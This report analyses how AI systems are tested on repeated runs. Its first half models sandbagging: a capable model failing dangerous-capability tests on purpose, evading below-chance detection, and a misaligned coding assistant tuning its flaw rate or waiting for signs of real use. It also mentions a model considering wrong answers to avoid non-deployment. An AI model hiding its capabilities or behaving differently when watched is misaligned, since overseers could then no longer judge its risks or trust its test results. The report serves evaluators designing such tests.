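AI developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the risk that a model will conceal what it can do (*sandbagging*), which might lead developers to deploy a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In this report's terms, a model passes the test when it is cleared, the good type is the incapable one, and ability counts against the candidate.

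Suppose an incapable system and a capable one are being tested for clearance, and they succeed on 20% and 80% of attempts at a dangerous task, respectively. The table gives each system's chance of clearance under four rules for three attempts.

| Rule for clearance | Incapable, always tries | Capable, always tries | Incapable, strategic | Capable, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one success | 0.896 | 0.104 | 1 | 1 |
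| First attempt fails | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one success | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.488 | 0.992 |
| At least two successes | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.896 |

The first rule works well if candidates always try, but it clears every strategic candidate. Requiring exactly one success, because three failures seem suspicious, makes the test worse. A capable system can almost always succeed once and then stop trying, while an incapable one often can't succeed at all.

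By the copying argument, no other rule can clear incapable systems more often than capable ones. Varying the tasks doesn't help as long as the capable system is at least as able at each of them, because it can adjust its effort task by task. With equal stakes, the tester can do no better than to clear everyone when most candidates are incapable and no one when most are capable, which requires no test.

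A threshold therefore loses nothing here, even in the strong sense. For any rule, let r be the highest chance of clearance it gives any incapable type. The tester could instead give a chance r of clearance to candidates who fail every attempt, and clear nobody else. Everyone would then fail on purpose and have the same chance r, so no incapable type would do worse than under the original rule and no capable type would do better. But the threshold does as well as every other rule only because no rule can give incapable types a better chance than capable ones.

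A success is still informative when a system can underperform on purpose. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that tests of such a system can establish a lower bound on its capability, but not an upper bound.

### What the copying argument assumes

The argument requires a candidate that wants to be cleared and knows enough about its ability to match a weaker candidate's success rate. If the rule clears low scores, the candidate doesn't need that knowledge, because it can fail on purpose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that researchers have occasionally found models strategically underperforming on evaluations.

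The candidate must also be able to fail deliberately without being detected, which is harder on multiple-choice questions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a method that clinical psychologists use to detect people who feign impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores near chance, so a score well below chance suggests they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 20 questions with two options each, a guesser gets five or fewer right only about 2% of the time.

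Checking for below-chance scores catches only candidates that choose wrong answers more often than they would by guessing. A capable candidate that answers at random produces the same results as one that knows nothing. *Below-Chance Blindness* also found that small language models told to underperform did not avoid the correct answers, so a tester can't rely on below-chance scores to expose them.

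### When candidates want different verdicts

A candidate that doesn't want to pass can change which task is best, even when group monotonicity holds. In Deb and Stewart's Example 3, an employer uses a one-attempt test to assign workers to two departments. Good and bad types are equally likely, and each wants the department the employer would choose for it, so the good type wants to pass and the bad type wants to fail.

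On an easy task, both types succeed 90% of the time if they try. On a hard task, the good type succeeds 80% of the time and the bad type 10%. If everyone tried, the easy task would be useless and the employer would earn 0.35 from the hard one. But the bad type fails either task on purpose, so the employer should use the task that the good type is more likely to pass. The employer earns 0.45 from the easy task and 0.40 from the hard one.

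The best verdict is still a threshold, and the choice of task matters less in a longer test. With three attempts and one success required, the easy task yields 0.4995 and the hard one 0.496.

### Limiting a system to what it has shown

A tester can also discourage underperformance by granting graded permissions instead of a single pass or fail. In an example by Bergemann and colleagues, an AI system must choose an action to suit a situation, and both are represented by numbers. Its capability is the highest action it can take, and its bias is how far its preferred action is above the right one. The tester evaluates the system and then caps its actions. A system can pose as less capable than it is, but not as more capable.

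If the tester knew the system's capability c and bias b, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b. If more capable systems are less biased, the best cap rises with capability, so a system that hides its ability gets a tighter cap. The tester then does as well as if it had known the capability from the start.

Suppose instead that bias grows with capability, as b = 0.4c − 0.1. The best cap is then 0.78 for a system with capability 0.8 but only 0.70 for one with capability 1, so the stronger system would pose as the weaker one. To prevent this, the tester must never lower the cap as demonstrated capability rises. Bergemann and colleagues show that one cap for every system then does just as well, so evaluation adds nothing. If capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75.

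When ability counts against the candidate, permissions help because the tester never has to allow a system more than it has shown it can do. A system that poses as weak therefore gives up some access, but it would give up nothing if it only needed to be cleared.

### Testing a system that may be strategic

Kovařík and colleagues argue that tests of advanced AI should account for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. They recommend using game theory to check the arguments that developers base on test results.

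Their example is a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case its goal is to introduce security flaws. The developer runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if no test reveals a deliberate flaw. This is a threshold verdict with no failures allowed. If a misaligned assistant introduced flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, the chance that an assistant with a clean record was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

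A strategic assistant chooses how often it introduces flaws. Suppose it can't distinguish tests from real use, and values only the flaws it introduces after deployment. It then maximises (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p by choosing a rate p of 1 in 1,001. At this rate it passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, and then introduces about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean record now leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. More testing would do more to restrain a misaligned assistant than to identify it. With 10,000 tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time, but the expected number of flaws in 10,000 uses would fall to about one.

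If the assistant can always tell when it is being tested, it behaves well in every test and the results are worthless. Partial recognition can be just as damaging, because an assistant that often sees unmistakable signs of real use can wait for such a sign before it misbehaves, and extra tests then do nothing to catch it.

### Using the sequence of scores

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) study whether a tester can tell deliberate underperformance from inability by looking at the whole sequence of scores. In their model, a system completes 50 tasks and is scored from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous) on each. If its running total reaches a limit, the tester doesn't release it. Otherwise, it is free to act unsupervised for a further period.

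The system values dangerous actions for their own sake, both during the test and afterwards, so it loses something by holding back, unlike in Deb and Stewart's model. With a limit of 1,000, its best plan is to take the most dangerous action on roughly the first five to ten tasks and mostly safer actions after that. With a limit of 200, it has to hold back sooner and more consistently.

The verdict depends only on the total, but a strategic system's behaviour depends on how close it is to the limit and how many tasks remain. The order of the scores can therefore help reveal such a system. Dyer and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to distinguish a system that follows its best strategic plan from one that always takes the least dangerous of its five actions. They simulated 10,000 sequences for each type of system.

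With a limit of 500, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly, even when the period after release was 10²⁰⁰ tasks long. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once that period reached 100 tasks.

The difference may arise because, in the model, a system that cares enormously about release takes no risk of reaching the limit, but near the end of the test it can take some dangerous actions without that risk. With a limit of 500, a system whose total is below 50 can score 90 on each of the last five tasks and still be released, but those late scores reveal what kind of system it is. With a limit of 100, it can safely score 90 only on the last task, and only if its total is still below 10.

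Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the system unaware of how strict the limit is and how long it might act freely afterwards. They also warn that a more sophisticated system could anticipate the statistical test and change its behaviour to evade it. In their model, any system can perfectly imitate an incapable one by choosing the least dangerous action every time. A system that cared only about release could do this without sacrificing anything it valued, and evaluators would learn nothing from its scores.

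### Systems that simply try

These concerns apply only to systems that respond strategically to the test, and many current systems may not do so in a given case. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 learned that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It considered giving wrong answers, recognised that the situation might be a test of its behaviour, and submitted the correct ones. If a system always tries to succeed, the theory for passive candidates applies with the verdicts reversed. When the attempts are alike, the tester can ignore the order of results and clear systems with few enough successes.

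Kovařík and colleagues accept that strategic behaviour may not have been a serious concern in AI testing so far, but they argue against waiting for clearer evidence. Testers might not notice deliberate underperformance, and countermeasures take time to develop.

Recent models make it harder to assume that a candidate is passive. The news publication Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can tell when it is being evaluated, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this limited the value of its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. However, a system that knows it is being tested may still try its best.

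A tester may also face a mixture of passive and strategic systems. Suppose 10% of capable systems fail every attempt on purpose and all other systems try. Under the rule "at most one success in three", the share of capable systems that the tester clears rises from 10.4% to 19.4%. Allowing at most four successes in ten attempts would reduce that share to 10.6%. More attempts cannot bring it below 10% as long as the tester clears systems that fail every attempt.

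## How are counts and thresholds used to judge AI systems on repeated runs?

Evaluators usually assume that an AI system performs as well as it can, so they run it several times on each task and count the successes. The two most common summaries use the lowest and highest thresholds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If each run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. For three runs at p = 0.7, these are 0.973 and 0.343.

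### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators can estimate both measures from c successes in n runs, for any k up to n. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, the standard estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a system succeeds in seven of ten runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. One choice contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 119/120 = 0.992 for pass@3 and 35/120 = 0.292 for pass^3. The same method works for thresholds in between. At least two of the three runs succeed in 98 of the choices, so the estimate for that threshold is 98/120 = 0.817.

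Both estimates depend only on the count, because they average over every possible choice of runs. An estimate from only the first three runs would also be right on average, but it would ignore the other seven. At p = 0.7, the standard error of the pass^3 estimate would be 0.47 with three runs, compared with 0.22 with all ten. Even 0.22 is large relative to the true value of 0.343, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of pass^3 on a single task.

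A simpler estimate of pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is (c/n)ᵏ, where c is the number of successes in n runs. This estimate is too high on average. With ten runs, p = 0.7 and k = 3, it averages 0.386, while the true value is 0.343. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, gives both estimates.

Evaluators have to estimate pass^k and pass@k separately for each task and then average the results. Suppose one system succeeds half the time on each of two tasks, while another always succeeds on the first and never on the second. Both have an average success rate of 50%, so evaluators can't tell them apart by their total number of successes. But pass^2 averages 0.25 for the first system and 0.5 for the second, while pass@2 averages 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

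Whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on the measure. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a method that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. On 800 function-calling tasks with three runs each, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all nine models, but the share solved at least once fell for five of them.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a language model before and after further training on the same business tasks as *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Training clearly raised the average success rate, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Milletarì and Kundu think the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could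 already sometimes solve. Such progress barely changes pass@20, since a task solved 30% of the time already has a pass@20 above 0.999.

Pass@k is the natural measure when someone can easily check the results and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a system that has to work every time without supervision.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

Evaluators who want a verdict also need to know whether they have enough runs. The tool AgentAssay (Bhardwaj, 2026) checks whether an AI agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

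The interval depends only on the number of runs and successes, so this rule is equivalent to two thresholds on the number of successes. If the required rate is 85%, the thresholds are as follows.

| Runs | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 or fewer | 38–47 | 48 or more |
| 200 | 160 or fewer | 161–179 | 180 or more |

An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, but one that succeeds in 180 of 200 passes, even though both succeeded 90% of the time. An agent whose true success rate is 90% has an 11% chance of passing a 50-run test and a 56% chance of passing a 200-run test. When it doesn't pass, the verdict is almost always inconclusive rather than a fail.

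AgentAssay counts a set of test scenarios as passed only if every scenario passes. This all-success threshold becomes harder to meet as the set grows. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 50 independent scenarios would pass the whole set less than 8% of the time.

Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000 for complex agents built on frontier models. Because of this cost, AgentAssay also offers Wald's sequential test.

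Bhardwaj's worked example uses the same success rates (90% and 80%) and error limits (5% and 10%) as the earlier illustration of Wald's test. It gives average lengths of about 52 runs for the better agent and 34 for the worse one. Both figures are too low. Once a sign error in the first formula is corrected, Bhardwaj's own formulas give about 54 runs for each agent. The lower bound in Coad's notes shows that no test with those error rates can have a shorter average. A fixed-length test needs about 100 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half for either agent, while Bhardwaj claims a saving of 69% for the worse one.

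The saving was larger in the experiments, where Wald's test stopped after 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed-length test. However, the agents in this comparison succeeded in every run, and a given sequential test always stops at the same point when there are no failures. The 78% saving therefore applies to agents that never fail. Testing an agent close to the required success rate would take many more runs.

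Bhardwaj also tested a method that compares "behavioural fingerprints", which include the number of tokens an agent produces and the structure of its steps. This method flagged changes in 86% of cases, while the tests based on success counts flagged none. But success rates hadn't changed, so there was no decline for those tests to detect. Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberately degraded agents for later work, so it is unclear how well either method detects a real fall in quality.

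### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Some evaluators want to estimate a system's success rate without setting a pass mark. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. After each batch of runs, the software computes a 97% *credible interval*, a range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability under the statistical model's assumptions. By default, it stops testing when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

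The software applies the rule to individual test items and groups of items, such as all the questions in one benchmark. A statistical model pools information across the items in a group but lets their difficulty vary.

Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. The evaluators completed all the runs, so Pilditch could compare the full results with those at the point where the software would have stopped. The rule would have cut 57–97% of the runs. The largest cuts came with scores on a continuous scale, which carry more information than a pass or fail. In the three pass/fail settings, the rule would have cut 59–84% of the runs. Across all nine settings, scores from the shortened tests differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

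Agreement with the full test doesn't guarantee that the interval is reliable. In a separate simulation of pass/fail data, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch distinguishes between an interval's width and its accuracy, since the method guarantees a narrow interval but that interval can still miss the true value.

Running a system until the estimate of its success rate is precise enough is also inefficient if the evaluator only needs a verdict. If a system succeeds half the time on a single repeated task, it takes about 1,900 runs with a simple count to narrow a 97% interval to a width of five percentage points. Wald's test of a 90% success rate against 80% would usually fail the same system after about ten runs.

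Evaluators need to be more careful when success rates are low, because a single success may reveal a dangerous capability. A system that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's software multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop, so testing continues longer. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

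Pilditch's method assumes that results within each group are exchangeable and that items appear in random order. If a benchmark starts with its easiest questions, a test that stops early will overestimate the system. The evaluation software that the method works with doesn't randomize the order by default, so the evaluator has to turn this on.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two systems, an evaluator needs a count for each. Suppose one version of an AI system completes a long task in three of ten runs and a later version completes it in six of ten. If the two versions were equally able, the nine successes would be scattered at random over the twenty runs. The later version would then have at least six of them with probability

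(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 ≈ 0.18.

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 3 of 10 runs and a later version succeeds on 6 of 10. The success rate has doubled, but these counts alone don't establish an improvement. If the two versions were equally reliable, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). The later version would have needed eight successes to bring this probability below 5%. The same success rates over 30 runs each would bring it down to about 2%.

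Adding runs to a promising but inconclusive comparison and then repeating the test raises the error rate, as any repeated check of the data does. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a sequential test, to avoid this problem when comparing robot control programs. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and can stop at any point before it.

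STEP uses only the number of trials and the two success counts. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate evenly over the maximum number of trials. At each stage, it chooses as many pairs of success counts as it can for declaring a winner, while keeping the false-alarm rate within the share allotted so far. It checks this limit for pairs of equally good robots, since these are the hardest to distinguish from pairs that really differ.

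| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per program | Trials before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, two stages of training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, two sets of objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two programs | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two programs | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Large differences show up quickly, but 100 trials each weren't enough to show whether a gap of eight percentage points was real. In the cube-stacking comparison, two other sequential tests needed 329 and 417 trials, and STEP needed 32% fewer than the better of them. In a comparison covering several simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials, while the same two tests needed 554 and 578.

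### Using the scores within a run

The count treats each run as a single success or failure. But a long run contains many steps, and their order can show whether the agent is likely to succeed. Good steps after a poor one may mean that the agent corrected a mistake, while a poor step after good ones may mean that it has started to go wrong.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sequence of steps to stop failing runs early. A separate program, the verifier, scores each step. E-valuator then estimates the likelihood ratio of the ordered scores so far, which is how many times more probable they would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. It stops the run if this ratio rises above a threshold.

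The true ratio is unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from past runs. They set the limit from the highest ratio reached in each of a separate group of successful runs. This controls the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run, however long it lasts. The method needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. With exactly 59, the limit is the highest ratio that any of them reached.

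Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets and three agents. It controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives they tried, such as the verifier's raw scores. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of an agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

An evaluator who counts stopped runs as failures should adjust the threshold for the final verdict. If false alarms end 5% of successful runs, a system with a true success rate of 90% has a recorded rate of 85.5%. Its chance of meeting a threshold of at least 9 successes in 10 runs falls from 74% to 56%.

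### Many runs on few tasks

Benchmark tasks usually differ in difficulty. If the evaluator cares only about those particular tasks, extra runs can make the estimate of the average success rate as precise as desired. But if the tasks stand for a larger group, such as all the requests a customer might make, the evaluator also needs new tasks, because extra runs on the same ones don't show how success varies across the rest of the group.

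Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random and makes N runs on each. If v is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of the overall success rate is

v/M + q/(MN).

More runs per task reduce only the second term. For example, suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the evaluator can do 400 runs.

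| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.146 |

An evaluator who knows only that there were 400 runs would calculate a standard error of 0.025 in every case. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the third row and found a standard error of 0.073, about three times the 0.025 they got by treating every run as a new task. For the 20 tasks alone, the standard error was 0.020, so treating every run as a new task slightly overstates the uncertainty about the benchmark itself.

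The towel-folding comparison has the same issue. Snyder and colleagues' method assumes that each trial has a fresh random starting position, but their 50 trials used five starting positions ten times each. The result is good evidence about those five positions but weaker evidence about others.

When tasks differ in difficulty, some successes may also deserve more weight than others, as in the earlier examples. Both pass@k and pass^k average over tasks without such weights.

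### Runs that aren't independent

A provider may save, or *cache*, its responses to repeated requests, which Bhardwaj lists as a threat to independence. In the extreme case, all ten runs are copies of the first. The rule "at least 9 of 10" then depends on a single run, and a system with a 70% success rate passes 70% of the time instead of 15%. The results are still exchangeable, so an evaluator can't detect the problem from their order and would have to notice that the outputs are identical.

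A shared fault can also make results depend on one another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a run that ends in a system error as a failure. This is reasonable for measuring the service a customer receives, but an outage could make many runs fail at once, and the results would then be a poor measure of the model's ability.

Evaluators can also mistake parts of one run for separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises applying the pass@k formula to the test cases for a single program. If a program passes eight of ten tests, the system has made one attempt, and the two failures may come from the same bug.

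Order matters again if the model changes during the test. Suppose that halfway through ten runs, a provider replaces a model that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time. The test produces at least nine successes with probability 0.37, so the new model is more than twice as likely to pass as it would be if it had done all ten runs. An evaluator who knows when the change happened should ignore the first five results. Bhardwaj recommends finishing each test in less time than usually passes between providers' model updates.

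### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose system fails may repeat the test, which is a form of pass@k in which each "run" is a whole test. A system that succeeds on 70% of runs has a 0.149 chance of passing a test that requires at least 9 successes in 10 runs. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 0.384 with three tries and 0.80 with ten.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by counting every run. If all three tests go ahead, there are 30 results. When the system is equally likely to have a 90% or a 70% pass rate, the best threshold for distinguishing the two is 25 passes.

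| Rule | 90% system passes | 70% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 of 10, one try | 73.6% | 14.9% |
| At least 9 of 10, best of three tries | 98.2% | 38.4% |
| At least 25 of 30 | 92.7% | 7.7% |

The best-of-three rule wastes evidence because it treats a failed test with five successes the same as one with eight. If the developer reports only the successful test, the evaluator can't correct for earlier failed tests, because nine successes in ten results look the same whether they came from the first try or the tenth.

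### Letting the developer choose the number of runs

Even a developer who reports every run may gain by choosing how many to make. Suppose the evaluator requires a 90% success rate and accepts any number of runs. A weak system is more likely to pass with few runs, because luck has more influence on a short test.

The evaluator could instead require statistically significant evidence that the system is better than an 80% baseline. At the 5% significance level, a shorter test requires a higher success rate. The table compares the two rules.

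| Runs | Needed for a 90% success rate | 90% system passes | 70% system passes | Needed for significance | 90% system passes | 70% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 67.7% | 3.5% | 20 | 12.2% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 45 | 61.6% | 0.07% | 45 | 61.6% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 90 | 58.3% | under 0.01% | 87 | 87.6% | under 0.01% |

Both developers prefer the shortest test under the first rule. Under the second rule, the developer with the better system wants more runs, while the one with the weaker system still wants fewer.

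*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) analyses the second rule when evidence costs money. In the model, a regulator announces a significance level. A company that knows how effective its product is then decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run. The company can't falsify results, and it earns revenue only if the regulator approves the product.

A company whose product is worse than the baseline either doesn't apply or chooses the smallest trial the regulator allows, because more data would cost more and lower its chance of approval. Companies with better products weigh the cost of each extra observation against the higher chance of success. For any significance level, companies apply if their product's effectiveness is above a certain threshold and don't apply if it is below.

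Relaxing the significance level makes approval easier, which also attracts weaker products. A stricter level keeps out more weak products but may also discourage companies with good ones, especially if the expected revenue is low. Hossain and colleagues count it as an error when the maker of a good product never applies, just as when the regulator rejects a good product.

The cost of testing also affects whether a developer will retry after failing. If a system that succeeds on 70% of runs has a 14.9% chance of passing each ten-run test, another try is worthwhile whenever passing is worth more than the cost of about 67 runs. This calculation is the same after every failure, so a developer who found the first try worthwhile would keep trying until the system passed. The evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of tries or by adding new results to the old count.
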